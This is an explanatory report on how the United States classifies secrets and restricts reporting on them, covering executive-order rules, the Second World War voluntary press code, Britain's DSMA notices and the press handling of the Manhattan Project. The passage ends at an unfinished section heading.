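# Press censorship, publication bans and leak prosecutions: what journalists can report about secret government programs

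## How government secrets are defined and whom the rules bind

Governments use press censorship, publication bans and leak prosecutions to limit what journalists report about secret programs. In the United States, officials have asked editors to hold stories back, asked courts to forbid publication, and tracked down and prosecuted people who talked to reporters. The country has no standing censor in peacetime, but it has many rules on how the government makes and keeps its own secrets. Those rules bind the people who work with secrets far more tightly than the people who publish them.

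Presidents wrote most of these rules in executive orders, which are binding instructions to government departments. Franklin Roosevelt signed the first in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*, and his successors have replaced it several times. Barack Obama signed the current one, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. It was still in force in August 2025, when the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives office that oversees the system, published its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*. A review that White House staff began in 2022 had produced no new policy by then. In September 2026, Lauren Harper, a secrecy specialist at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, still treated it as the order in force in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification.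 Here's Where to Start*. Any president could replace the order by signing a new one. The main exception to presidential control is nuclear weapons information, or Restricted Data, which a statute makes secret from the moment it exists.

### Making a secret

To classify information is to mark it formally as secret and restrict it to approved people. Under the 2009 order an official may do so only if four conditions hold together:

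- The official holds "original classification authority", the power to make something secret in the first place.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had it produced, or controls it.
- The information falls within one of eight subject areas.
- The official judges that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

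The last condition requires only that the official be able to describe the damage. The document needs to give only a concise reason, and citing the subject area can be enough.

Officials set the classification level by the damage they expect disclosure to cause. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be "exceptionally grave". Officials with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and those with significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all must leave it unclassified.

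Six of the eight subject areas are military plans and weapons, intelligence and codes, foreign relations, information from foreign governments, the protection of nuclear materials, and weapons of mass destruction. The other two are much wider. One is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and the other is the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure. Together they could cover a good deal of advanced computing, including AI, but the order exempts basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

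Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if combining them reveals something new that meets the other tests. Reporters regularly combine information this way, but the order does not apply when they build the same picture from public records, because the government neither owns nor controls the result.

Few officials have the power to classify information originally, which means deciding for the first time that it must be secret. Nineteen agencies told the Information Security Oversight Office that 1,661 officials held this power in fiscal year 2024, 694 of them up to Top Secret. Far more people classify derivatively, which means they repeat or summarize existing secrets in new documents and carry the markings over, often using a written guide. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones,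 or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original. According to Harper's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the oversight office then stopped publishing the counts because the agencies' data were too poor to use. The public therefore doesn't know how many secrets there are, and the government may not know either.

Classification is supposed to expire, by default after ten years. An official may set a period of up to twenty-five years, and longer periods need special grounds. A leak does not end classification. People who hold clearances must still treat a widely published fact as secret, which is one reason officials so often refuse to confirm it. A president, however, can declassify information at will. In July, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* that Donald Trump had extended that freedom to a subordinate, and that former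 officials feared for intelligence secrets.

### Government ownership or control

For private technology, the second condition matters most. If a company develops a technique with its own money, on its own machines and without a government contract, the order does not cover it, however dangerous it may be. The government must first buy the information, pay for the work (information produced *for* the government counts), or bring the information under its control. The order defines many terms, but not "control". A dispute over whether officials could classify a company's own research would probably depend on what that word means.

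Once a company has a government contract, it must guard classified information as strictly as the government does. The defense secretary is responsible for inspections under the program that imposes this duty. If a contractor's employee creates something that seems to need classifying, the employee must protect it immediately and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Contracts can also bring other limits on disclosure. *'Nothing to see here'* (McAfee, 2026) described a November order that requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch.

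The June 2026 presidential order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shows how information about a private product can become a government secret. Section 3 directs several departments, with the National Security Agency involved, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The government can classify the test results because it produces them, but the company still owns the model and whatever it learned from its own tests. As the 2009 order is worded, an employee who described the company's tests to a reporter would be breaking a promise to an employer, while one who passed on the government's scores would be disclosing classified information.

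Agencies also restrict a large class of unclassified material, labeled "controlled unclassified information", which includes privacy records, business secrets and law enforcement files. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed legislation to let the defense secretary withhold such material from people who request public records, according to the CBS News article *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

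### Clearances, secrecy agreements and compartments

A person must meet three conditions before seeing classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, which in practice means a background check and a security clearance. The person must also have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the particular secret to do authorized government work.

A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give someone access to every Top Secret file. Officials decide who needs to know, and they can change their minds. Harper describes a recent case in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Iran war is unpopular. Hegseth thinks more secrecy will help*. In August 2026, several American commanders warned in a classified planning document against keeping troops across the Middle East. Days later, according to The Washington Post, the Defense Department removed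 decades of classified documents from an internal network, including the series that contained the warning. People who had passed every check lost access. Harper calls this retaliation, which fits the timing, but the timing does not prove the motive.

For the most sensitive work, the government adds a compartment, an extra restriction that limits a secret to named people whatever their clearance. The formal version in the 2009 order is the special access program. Only a few senior officials, such as the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, may create one, unless the president authorizes someone else. They may do so if a statute requires it, or if they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. The number of people with access has to be "reasonably small". For extraordinarily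 sensitive programs, an agency head may limit the oversight office's access to its director.

Compartments reduce the number of people who could talk to a reporter, and each of those people knows that any later search for the source will begin with a short list of suspects.

### The ban on hiding wrongdoing

The order forbids officials to use classification to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or bureaucratic mistakes, spare a person or agency embarrassment, restrain competition, or keep information that needs no protection from the public. The White House's 1982 order on national security information had the same rule in nearly the same words.

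A ban on classifying information to hide embarrassment is hard to enforce, partly because it depends on the official's purpose. A report on a failed operation may embarrass an agency and also describe methods that an enemy could use. An official who classifies it can cite the methods as the reason, and a reviewer would have to show that this reason was a pretext.

Few people can challenge a classification. The order creates no rights that an outsider can enforce against the government. Insiders with access may bring challenges, and under the order agencies must encourage them to do so and protect them from retribution. In fiscal year 2024, only one such challenge, from inside the National Security Agency, reached the interagency appeals panel. The panel upheld the agency but required more precise markings. Agencies may have settled other challenges before they reached the panel, but one appeal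 a year is very few compared with millions of classification decisions.

Inspections are also limited. The Information Security Oversight Office made five on-site inspections that year and found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents it checked. The most common error was a missing list of sources, so the figure is evidence of careless paperwork but little evidence about cover-ups. Eight of the nine classification guides its inspectors reviewed fell short of the requirements, which is perhaps more important because derivative classifiers copy their decisions from such guides.

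Members of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document and, if it refuses, can eventually appeal to the same panel. In fiscal year 2024 the panel ruled on 14 of these appeals, covering 33 documents. It released 20 of the documents in full and 6 in part. Those papers were old, some of them about Laos in 1961, so the result mainly shows that they had stayed secret after the reasons for secrecy had passed. The panel also closed 44 appeals on administrative grounds and received 34 new ones. About 1,200 were waiting, and at that pace the panel would need about fifty years to clear them.

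A judge can review a classification decision under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* gives the text that lets agencies withhold classified records, which covers only those "in fact properly classified". A requester who sues can therefore contest the classification itself. This is a real check, but the requester has to know enough to ask for the document and then argue about it when only the other side has read it. The 2009 order also lets an agency classify a document after receiving a request for it, if a senior official takes part and the document meets the usual tests.

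The order provides the same range of penalties, from a reprimand to dismissal, for needless secrecy and for leaking, but leaking carries more risk. An official who leaks may also be prosecuted under the Espionage Act of 1917, while no comparable statute threatens one who classifies too much. Harper wants Congress to write the classification rules itself and to fine the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify. A bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan recommended legislation in 1997, and Congress largely ignored it. Congress did pass a Reducing Over-Classification Act in 2010, which the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* describes. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the government, is still complaining about overclassification. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026)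 lists seventeen interview transcripts and a summary of presidential intelligence briefings from the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. They remain classified against that commission's stated wishes.

A serious argument for leaving these judgments to the executive is that the people who run a program usually know best what an adversary could do with a given detail. But disclosure would also embarrass them, and the present system has no good way to tell whether they want secrecy to protect security or to avoid embarrassment.

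### Insiders and publishers

The order's penalties apply to federal officers and employees and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. Reporters, editors and publishers are not listed, and the order provides no sanction for a newspaper that keeps and prints classified material. A related regulation directs anyone who learns of classified material outside government control to contact the oversight office. In fiscal year 2024, three organizations and one individual did so.

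Secrecy rules bind insiders more tightly than publishers because insiders signed an agreement to limit their speech in exchange for access. The agreement can also require prepublication review, under which former officials submit their writing to the government before they publish it. Publishers have signed no such agreement, and the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". That protection is strong but not absolute, and lawyers still argue over whether the Espionage Act could be used against a newspaper. So far, though, newspapers that print secrets have faced much less risk than the insiders who disclose them, who can lose their careers and perhaps spend years in prison.

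An insider who exposes a crime has one argument under the order, which penalizes disclosing information that was "properly classified". If an official classified the document to hide a violation of law, the classification was improper. But the insider would be making this argument after the disclosure, probably having already lost their clearance and job.

Suppose an engineer on a classified AI project believes managers have hidden alarming test results and considers calling a reporter. The government can act at several points.

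**Before the engineer talks.** The secrecy agreement makes talking costly, and a compartment keeps down the number of people who have anything to tell.

Before a story runs, officials can ask the editor to withhold it, either case by case or through a voluntary press code, which is published guidance with no legal penalty for ignoring it. If the editor refuses, government lawyers can ask a judge for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication.

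After the story runs, the FBI can open a leak investigation to identify the source. Prosecutors can then charge the engineer under the Espionage Act.

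## The voluntary press code of the Second World War

From January 1942 to August 1945, the United States asked its newspapers and radio stations to censor themselves. The Office of Censorship gave them a short code listing the kinds of information an enemy might find useful, and editors judged their own stories against it. The agency could not fine or jail an editor who ignored the code. It also had a much larger job, reading the mail and cables that crossed the border, and its decisions there had the force of law.

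Congress passed that law, the First War Powers Act, on December 18, 1941, eleven days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. It let the president censor any communication between the United States and a foreign country, and it set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for evasion. The next day Franklin Roosevelt created the Office by executive order and gave its director, Byron Price, "absolute discretion" over such communications, as McDaniel (1972) recounts in *The war on words*, a thesis that draws on letters from Price. Price was fifty and had been executive news editor of the Associated Press. The act did not cover what newspapers printed for readers at home. Price had only Roosevelt's instruction to "coordinate the voluntary effort of press and radio" for that.

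### Compulsory control at the border

By February 1943 the Office employed 14,462 people, most of whom worked on mail. More than a million letters a day passed through their stations. Postal censors checked the addresses against a watch list, opened the letters that matched, and could cut passages from them or impound them. Cable censors could delay, reword or suppress a message, and telephone censors could cut off a call. In August 1943 American and British officials banned flower orders by cable between the United States and Europe, because the kind or number of flowers might carry a code.

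Compulsory censorship also covered the stories that foreign correspondents sent by cable, and it went beyond military secrets. Censors cut a reference to an Erskine Caldwell novel from a dispatch by the British correspondent Alex Faulkner. When he asked in another cable whether winning the war required the English to believe that America had no poverty and no race problems, they cut that too. A former chief postal censor told McDaniel that his staff removed unfavorable descriptions of American political and social conditions from private letters because they thought enemy propagandists could use them.

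The Office also passed copies of intercepted letters to other departments, which led to its worst scandal. Vivien Kellems was an industrialist who had withheld her income tax and urged other employers to do the same. In 1944 the columnist Drew Pearson and a congressman publicly quoted her private letters to a German in Argentina. A Senate committee concluded that someone in government had leaked them but never found out who. Kellems blamed the Roosevelt administration, and Price said nobody in his office was responsible.

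### What the code asked

Voluntary censorship took less than one percent of the Office of Censorship's budget and staff. According to Peter Duffy in the Columbia Journalism Review, the press and broadcasting divisions had sixteen people each at the end of 1942, and about forty informal "missionaries" watched regional papers. They dealt with more than 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weekly and semiweekly papers and 925 radio stations. John Sorrells, an assistant director, called the arrangement a "gentlemen's agreement" (reprinted in Summers, *Wartime Censorship of Press and Radio*, 1942).

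The first codes came out on January 15, 1942, in a five-page version for the press and a seven-page version for radio. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943), the fourth edition, told broadcasters to ask themselves one question: "Is this information of value to the enemy?" Its main requests were to keep the following off the air:

- The identity, location, cargo and ports of naval and merchant ships "in any waters", with a general exception for merchant traffic on the Great Lakes.
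- The location, strength, equipment and destination of military units. Stations could name soldiers in American training camps.
- Weather forecasts other than the Weather Bureau's, and most mentions of wind direction or barometric pressure.
- Production rates for specific war goods, though stations could report general progress on planes or tanks.
- "New or secret Allied military weapons", the plants making them, and "formulas, processes or experiments connected with war production".

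The last request was broad enough to cover most weapons research, though the Office had also sent editors a separate request about atomic research in June 1943.

A station could broadcast any of these banned items once an "appropriate authority" released it. The commanding officer in the combat zone or the Army's public relations bureau could release news of damage from an enemy attack on land, and the War Department could release news about prisoners of war. The code's rationale was that the government was in the best position to decide "when disclosure is timely". Price did not try to censor the government itself, and people called members of Congress the "531 holes in Byron's Code" because they talked so freely.

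Reporters who wanted access to a war zone or a restricted plant had to sign an agreement to submit their stories to military censors, and the code offered them no appeal. One group that toured a weapons factory in 1942 had to delete the caliber of a new machine gun, even though local papers had already printed it.

Price's staff revised the code four times. The June 1942 edition kept nearly all weather news off the radio except for emergency warnings. That August, Eleanor Roosevelt wrote in her newspaper column that she had received "a very stern letter" for describing the weather on her travels, according to Hanyok (2002), a National Security Agency historian's review, in the CIA's journal, of a book about the Office. The June edition also asked the media not to disclose diplomatic negotiations prematurely. After protests, Price narrowed the request to negotiations connected with the war.

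The February 1943 edition invited editors to appeal to the Office whenever another official made an unreasonable request. McDaniel thinks overreach by military censors prompted this. By December 1943 radio stations could again mention rain. The last edition, issued in May 1945 after Germany's surrender, covered both press and radio in fewer than three pages and no longer mentioned weather or sabotage. Price canceled it on August 15, the day after the victory over Japan.

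### From the newsroom to the censor

An editor who was unsure whether the code allowed a story could telephone the Office at any hour. The staff might say that the code did not apply, suggest a cut, or refer the editor to the authority that could release the information.

The best-known query concerned General George Patton, who slapped a soldier in a Sicilian hospital in August 1943. Correspondents in the field knew about it, but General Dwight Eisenhower asked them to hold the story, and they agreed. Months later Pearson prepared to tell it on his national radio program, and the Office received the item before he went on the air. An official called Price at home. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Price did not much like the story but said he had no authority to stop it, because it revealed no military secret. Pearson broadcast it, and Patton struggled to keep his job.

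Accounts differ on the Army's role. Hanyok writes that Eisenhower approved publication, while Price's assistant Theodore Koop recalled that military authorities tried to suppress the story even after it had reached the United States. In both accounts, the civilian censors allowed the story to be published.

If Price had objected, Pearson could still have gone ahead, and the Office's main recourse would have been to name him publicly, as it did with the Philadelphia *Daily News* in 1942. That May, the Office had asked editors to say nothing about a coming visit by the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. The *Daily News* printed one sentence about him in a chatty column on page 12, and few people noticed. After the visit, Price thanked the press and radio for their silence, named the *Daily News* as the one exception, and said its publisher had given no satisfactory explanation. *Time*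 magazine attacked the blackout as political censorship, arguing that it had protected a pending agreement with the Soviet Union from the American public.

Other parts of the government had stronger powers. The Justice Department could prosecute under the Espionage Act, although the only breach of the code it considered serious enough was the *Chicago Tribune*'s 1942 story on the battle of Midway. The Post Office could revoke a publication's mailing privileges. It did so to *Social Justice*, the antisemitic weekly of the radio priest Charles Coughlin, which then stopped publishing. *The New Republic* counted nearly forty magazines that had lost their privileges by October 1942, a figure Price later said seemed too high. These cases mostly concerned sedition rather than the code, but an editor deciding whether to cooperate with the government would have known about them.

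### Why editors complied

No print journalist and only one radio journalist deliberately broke the code after learning of it and understanding its intent. This is the main finding of *Secrets of Victory* (Sweeney, 2001), the fullest history of the program and the book that Hanyok reviewed. Thousands of other violations were inadvertent, many by people who had never received the code, had not read it or had misunderstood it. About half of all violations concerned the weather.

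The finding is impressive, but it depends on judging what editors intended. The *Daily News* said its breach was an accident, but Price was not convinced. The Office's records also leave out a great deal. They list the inquiries the Office received, but, as Sweeney points out, nobody can reconstruct the decisions editors made without consulting it. Some editors probably dropped stories that the code would have allowed.

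Support for the war is the most obvious reason for compliance. In a poll during the first week of the war, 85 percent of Americans approved of the government's delay in releasing news about Pearl Harbor. Even the *Chicago Tribune*, which detested Roosevelt, accepted the need for a code. According to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry, the press cooperated less in later wars, perhaps because this one was more widely accepted. Still, many publishers complied only halfheartedly with the restrictions on printing weather news, which they thought pointless because a spy who read it would still have to get it to a submarine.

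It helped that Price knew hundreds of journalists, believed that people did more when asked than when ordered, and told his staff to be courteous. In early 1942 Time reported that most editors trusted him to treat them as favorably as he could, and that the press had largely asked for a code because it wanted to know what it could print. A common rule also had a commercial advantage, because an editor who held a story back had less reason to fear that a rival would run it.

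Duffy stresses that Price had only newspapers and radio to watch, but that still meant thousands of outlets. It probably helped Price more that nearly every outlet had an owner and an editor whom the Office could telephone, and a business that would suffer if he named it as a danger to the troops.

Editors also feared that a law would replace the code. Early in 1942 the Justice Department drafted a "War Secrets Bill" that would have made it a crime to publish the contents of any document a department had marked secret or confidential. Price told the attorney general, Francis Biddle, that the bill would end voluntary censorship, and it died in committee. But when the columnist Westbrook Pegler announced that he would report Roosevelt's next domestic trip in advance, Price himself warned Pegler's syndicate that widespread defiance would lead to compulsory censorship, and Pegler did not publish.

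Radio stations had even less freedom to refuse, because each needed a federal license. When Price asked whether he could close some small radiotelegraph companies, Biddle responded in May 1942 by offering him something close to control of the radio industry. Biddle argued that Congress had given the president power over communications with foreign countries, and that this power would be "illusory" if it did not cover domestic broadcasts, which listeners abroad could pick up. Price declined because he believed a takeover would need a huge bureaucracy, tend to outlast the war and undermine voluntary censorship of the press. Foreign-language stations had less freedom than other stations. By 1943 their code stated that the Office was responsible for removing broadcasters who endangered the war effort, although in at least one case Price got his way by persuading the station manager.

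These pressures all worked at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Price kept the possibility of compulsion in the background and rarely had to mention it, but it was there from the beginning. The system was only partly voluntary, because refusal might have led to a law.

### What voluntary restraint hid

Reporters worried from the start that officials would use the war to hide their failures. In December 1941 Time warned against secrets that were "pretexts for concealing military or political ineptitude". Critics soon had examples from the Navy, which waited 65 days to announce the loss of the cruisers *Quincy*, *Vincennes* and *Astoria*. Australia announced the loss of its own cruiser in the same action after ten days. The US Navy announced its losses together with news of six enemy ships sunk in a different battle. After the 1942 raid on Tokyo, the city's radio reported that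 Japan had captured four American airmen. The US government waited six months to confirm this, which kept the news only from Americans, since Japan already knew.

Race was another sensitive subject. In April 1942 a fight between Black and white soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, left three dead. The Army kept the story off the radio with the Office's support, but newspapers carried it the next day.

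The clearest harm came from the balloon bombs that Japan began sending across the Pacific in late 1944. The Office asked the media to say nothing, so that Japan would not learn whether the balloons were arriving. In May 1945 a church group in Oregon found one on the ground, and it exploded, killing five children and a woman. Newspapers had to attribute the deaths to an explosion of undetermined cause. They could report on the balloons in general terms only after parents demanded to know why the Army was warning schoolchildren. Hanyok writes that Price had sought to release some information about the danger and that the Navy refused. The secrecy made military sense, but it may have cost lives because the people at risk did not know what to avoid.

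Price told his critics that the code covered security and left opinion alone. He told McDaniel that the Office "never interfered in any manner with editorial opinion" and made a point of ignoring criticism of the government. In his final report, he warned that the government could not and should not restrain editorial opinion, according to *Must Be Limited*, a newspaper dispatch of December 1945. Time reported that he also wrote there that censorship must "hold to the single purpose" of keeping dangerous information from the enemy, and that only people who dislike censorship should be allowed to practice it.

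The Patton decision supports him. But the code warned broadcasters against revealing unreleased facts "under the guise of opinion, speculation, or prediction", and the Office later applied that warning very broadly. After the Soviet Union renounced its neutrality pact with Japan in April 1945, the Office stopped the American press from speculating about whether the Soviets would join the war against Japan. British papers that did speculate went on sale in Washington. Price said such speculation might provoke a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union and cost American lives.

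His defense also leaves out the "appropriate authority" rule, which let the Navy decide when to release news of its own losses. Even if Price judged every query fairly, the public could still learn of a defeat two months late. Roosevelt benefited similarly, because the code covered his movements and Price answered only to him. Hanyok notes that Sweeney suggested Roosevelt abused this arrangement to hide his failing health during the 1944 election campaign.

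### Britain's DSMA notices

During the war Britain combined advice to editors with a criminal penalty. Newspapers could publish without asking, but a regulation exposed them to prosecution if they printed information of substantial use to the enemy. According to MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46*, the censor's stamp on a story protected them completely under that regulation. The history counts no more than half a dozen prosecutions of newspapers for censorship offenses during the war. American clearance gave less protection. In 1943 the US Navy impounded four books about submarines that Price's office had already approved.

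Britain also has a voluntary system, which dates from 1912 and still operates in peacetime. The Defence and Security Media Advisory Committee, made up of government officials and media representatives, issues DSMA notices, formerly called D-notices. Five standing notices ask editors to seek advice before publishing damaging details about military operations and plans, weapons, special forces and intelligence work, sensitive sites, or people in sensitive jobs. Editors consult the committee's secretary and may reject the advice. The notices have no legal force, but the Official Secrets Acts still apply. Unlike the British committee, the American board that advised Price consisted entirely of government officials.

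Editors have sometimes published stories against the committee secretary's advice or without seeking it. In 1967 the *Daily Express* reported that the government routinely collected cables leaving Britain, although the secretary had tried to dissuade its reporter, Chapman Pincher. Prime Minister Harold Wilson accused the paper of breaching two D-notices. An inquiry under Lord Radcliffe found that it had not, but the government rejected the finding. In 2013 *The Guardian* published its first stories from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, without consulting the secretary, though it did consult him about later ones. The system depends on editors trusting the committee, and they are least likely to ask its advice about stories on secret government surveillance.

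### Standby plans after 1945

The American code ended with the war, but planning for another one continued. The government kept a shadow organization whose director-designate would take charge of censorship if a major war broke out. Price filled that role after leaving a United Nations post in 1954. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy asked him whether he would serve again if the United States went to war with the Soviet Union.

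Price was past seventy and asked to be replaced. He told McDaniel that a new generation ran the news desks and that he no longer had the contacts to do the job. Lyndon Johnson chose Koop to succeed him. Richard Nixon later released Koop, and the government abolished the position in December 1970. The planning moved to the Office of Emergency Preparedness under a new name, the Wartime Information Security Program. In 1972 its staff were studying how to censor television, communications satellites and laser messages.

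## How the atomic bomb was kept out of the news

The Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, was the hardest test of the voluntary press code. About 130,000 people worked on it, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. Its main sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Hanford, Washington, and Los Alamos, New Mexico, were too big to hide. Yet most Americans first heard of an atomic bomb on August 6, 1945, when the White House announced that the United States had dropped one on Hiroshima.

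### A subject already in print

The idea of an atomic bomb was public long before the war. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, and after the discovery of uranium fission in 1938, the popular press speculated freely about new explosives. In September 1940, William Laurence, a science reporter at The New York Times, explained atomic energy in an article for the *Saturday Evening Post*. He expected the article to cause an uproar in Washington, but he heard nothing.

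Scientists began withholding information about atomic research before newspapers did. The editors of *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, feared that Germany would use American research, so they held back papers relevant to the bomb until 1946, according to APS News (2024). *Time* reported during the war that the journal had shrunk from two issues a month to one, and that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret.

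By 1943 security officers were trying to withdraw material that had already been published. They asked libraries across the country to take Laurence's article off the shelves, Sweeney writes. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted the name of anyone who borrowed it. Edward Adler became a suspect this way, though he had only wanted to learn more about gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium.

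### The request of June 28, 1943

The Office of Censorship did not learn of the project until March 30, 1943, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017). By then, newspapers in Tennessee and Washington State were reporting enormous construction contracts, and the Army wanted a complete blackout. Nathaniel Howard, who ran the Office's press division, told the Army that this was impossible because much of the news had come from public records, and that trying to hide building sites with thousands of workers would only make reporters curious. He suggested sending editors in the two states a confidential note reminding them of the code's clause on secret weapons. Groves thought Howard's draft revealed "entirely too much".

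Meanwhile the British government revealed that saboteurs had blown up a heavy water plant in Norway. The New York Times explained in April that heavy water might help release "a devastating power" from the atom. Howard kept pressing, and in June he and General George Strong, the head of Army intelligence, agreed on a note to go out nationwide without naming any place. Strong whistled through his teeth when he heard how many people would see it. He proposed hiding uranium in a list of unimportant elements.

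Byron Price sent the note on June 28 to every newspaper and radio station in the country. It asked them to publish nothing about war experiments involving:

- "Atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting", or anything equivalent.
- The military use of radioactive materials, heavy water, high-voltage discharge equipment or cyclotrons, which are machines that accelerate particles.
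- Polonium, uranium, ytterbium, hafnium, protactinium, radium, rhenium, thorium, deuterium or their compounds.

The note alerted some 13,000 newsrooms to the government's interest in atomic weapons. In his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, Groves recalled agreeing to the request "most reluctantly" because it "automatically pointed out to the press that the government was interested". He later thought it had been wise and absolutely essential. The decoy elements can't have fooled anyone who knew some physics, since the first item on the list was atomic fission.

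The note, though, made editors less likely to print the secret by accident, and any who guessed it knew not to print their guess. The Associated Press was one of the few organizations to ask what the note was meant to hide. A censor admitted that the War and Navy Departments were working on something and said the AP would undoubtedly know if it was ever used. The trade magazine *Editor & Publisher* later wrote that the request had "sounded like Greek" to its readers, but that science writers stopped mentioning uranium and cyclotrons at once.

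The wording covered "war experiments" but not peaceful uses of atomic power, so the radio censors approved most of a Westinghouse script about the company's five-story atom smasher in Pittsburgh. Groves was furious. Price told his staff to be "most cautious" with the subject from then on.

### Breaches in the press and on the air

In September 1944 Groves's office sent the censors a list of published references to the project and related subjects, 77 of which had appeared since the note. Jack Lockhart, who had succeeded Howard, replied that journalists had passed up thousands of other opportunities, though his figure was a guess.

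In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) ranks an article in the *Cleveland Press* of March 13, 1944, as the worst leak. The columnist John Raper wrote it after a vacation in New Mexico. Under the headline "Forbidden City", he described a guarded town called Los Alamos with five or six thousand residents, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its "Mr. Big", and reported that mechanics there had to pass each piece of work to someone else before it was finished. He also repeated local guesses about the town's purpose, including poison gas, explosives and a beam that would stop the engines of German planes.

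Raper never mentioned an atomic bomb, but Wellerstein ranks the article so high because a spy could have combined the place, its size, the secrecy and the name of a theoretical physicist. The Los Alamos security chief doubted that anyone could have prevented the article, since Raper had probably collected town gossip and looked Oppenheimer up in *Who's Who*. Groves kept other papers from picking up the story, and the Office stopped *Time* from running a follow-up about atom smashing. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

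Radio broadcasts came closer to revealing the real secret. In August 1944 the commentator Arthur Hale told roughly two million listeners that the Army would split the atom and soon have a weapon, and he mentioned Pasco, the town next to Hanford. The agency that wrote his script had not checked it against the censorship code, which nobody had shown Hale. Afterward he said he hoped the Germans had heard him and would surrender. The military wanted to put a censor in every radio station. The Office of Censorship talked them out of it and asked for all recordings of the program to be destroyed. Another broadcaster, Walter Winchell, threatened to "expose the whole business" unless the Army gave him details. His network promised to let the censors see any such script first.

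Some leaks came from officials, whose statements editors could normally print. The general in charge of the draft in Tennessee announced that a plant in his state was secretly making a weapon that might end the war. The story had been on the AP wire for 59 minutes before the censors learned of it, when a Knoxville paper called to ask permission to print it. The AP then asked its subscribers not to print it. Some afternoon papers were already on the press, and most of them removed the item at considerable expense. These removals are better evidence that editors cooperated than their silence about things they didn't know.

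According to Sweeney, Drew Pearson, the columnist who had exposed General Patton, knew about the bomb many months before the first test and kept it to himself. Unlike the Patton story, the bomb was a military secret covered by the code, and Pearson seems to have accepted the distinction.

### "Deadline" and other fiction

The note did not mention fiction, and in March 1944 *Astounding Science-Fiction* published Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", a story about an agent of the "Seilla" who must destroy a bomb built by the "Sixa" ("Allies" and "Axis" backward). Long passages explained how to separate uranium-235 and why the explosion might not stop. Cartmill had taken them almost word for word from letters by his editor, John W. Campbell, who had studied at MIT and followed everything published on the subject.

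An Army counterintelligence agent arrived at Campbell's office on March 8. In California, another agent recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and got the letter carrier to question Cartmill. Cartmill first boasted that he had worked out the science himself, but when an agent challenged this in May, he handed over Campbell's letters. Two acquaintances of Campbell's, an engineer and another science fiction writer, told investigators that the facts in the story were public. An intelligence officer at Oak Ridge objected that the story had gathered those facts in one convenient place and discussed steps the project was taking in secret.

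Campbell received a stern letter telling him to comply. The government could have barred *Astounding* from the mail, which the magazine depended on. *Scientifictionist*, a fan magazine, reported in 1946 that Campbell had won the argument by telling the Army that a sudden lack of atomic stories would tip off the enemy. *The New York Review of Science Fiction* gives a less flattering version, in which he printed no more atomic war stories for a year.

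The censors also complained to the publisher of *The Last Secret*, a thriller that quoted a prewar estimate of what a ten-pound uranium bomb would do. The publisher sold the reprint rights anyway. In April 1945 a newspaper comic strip showed Superman standing in the beam of a cyclotron, and the censors asked the strip's publishers to avoid the subject of atomic energy.

### What the 1,500 leaks were

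The project's official history records far more leaks than Groves's press list. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) quotes the history's figure of over 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people. Most seem to have been careless talk, and few resembled a modern leak to a reporter. The history separately lists more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage.

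Some investigations led nowhere. In 1943 Protestant ministers in the South began preaching about the "devastating energy" in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which they compared with the infinitely greater power of God. Agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The total number of investigations therefore depends on how hard the investigators looked as well as on how much people talked. An employee who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

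Two military intelligence officers also summoned Abe Krash, the editor of the University of Chicago's student newspaper, after it ran a profile of the physicist Arthur Compton. They told him the article could alert enemy spies to military research on the campus. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Krash later called this "kind of preposterous" because anyone could walk into the university dining hall and see Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard having lunch.

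### Compartments and cover stories

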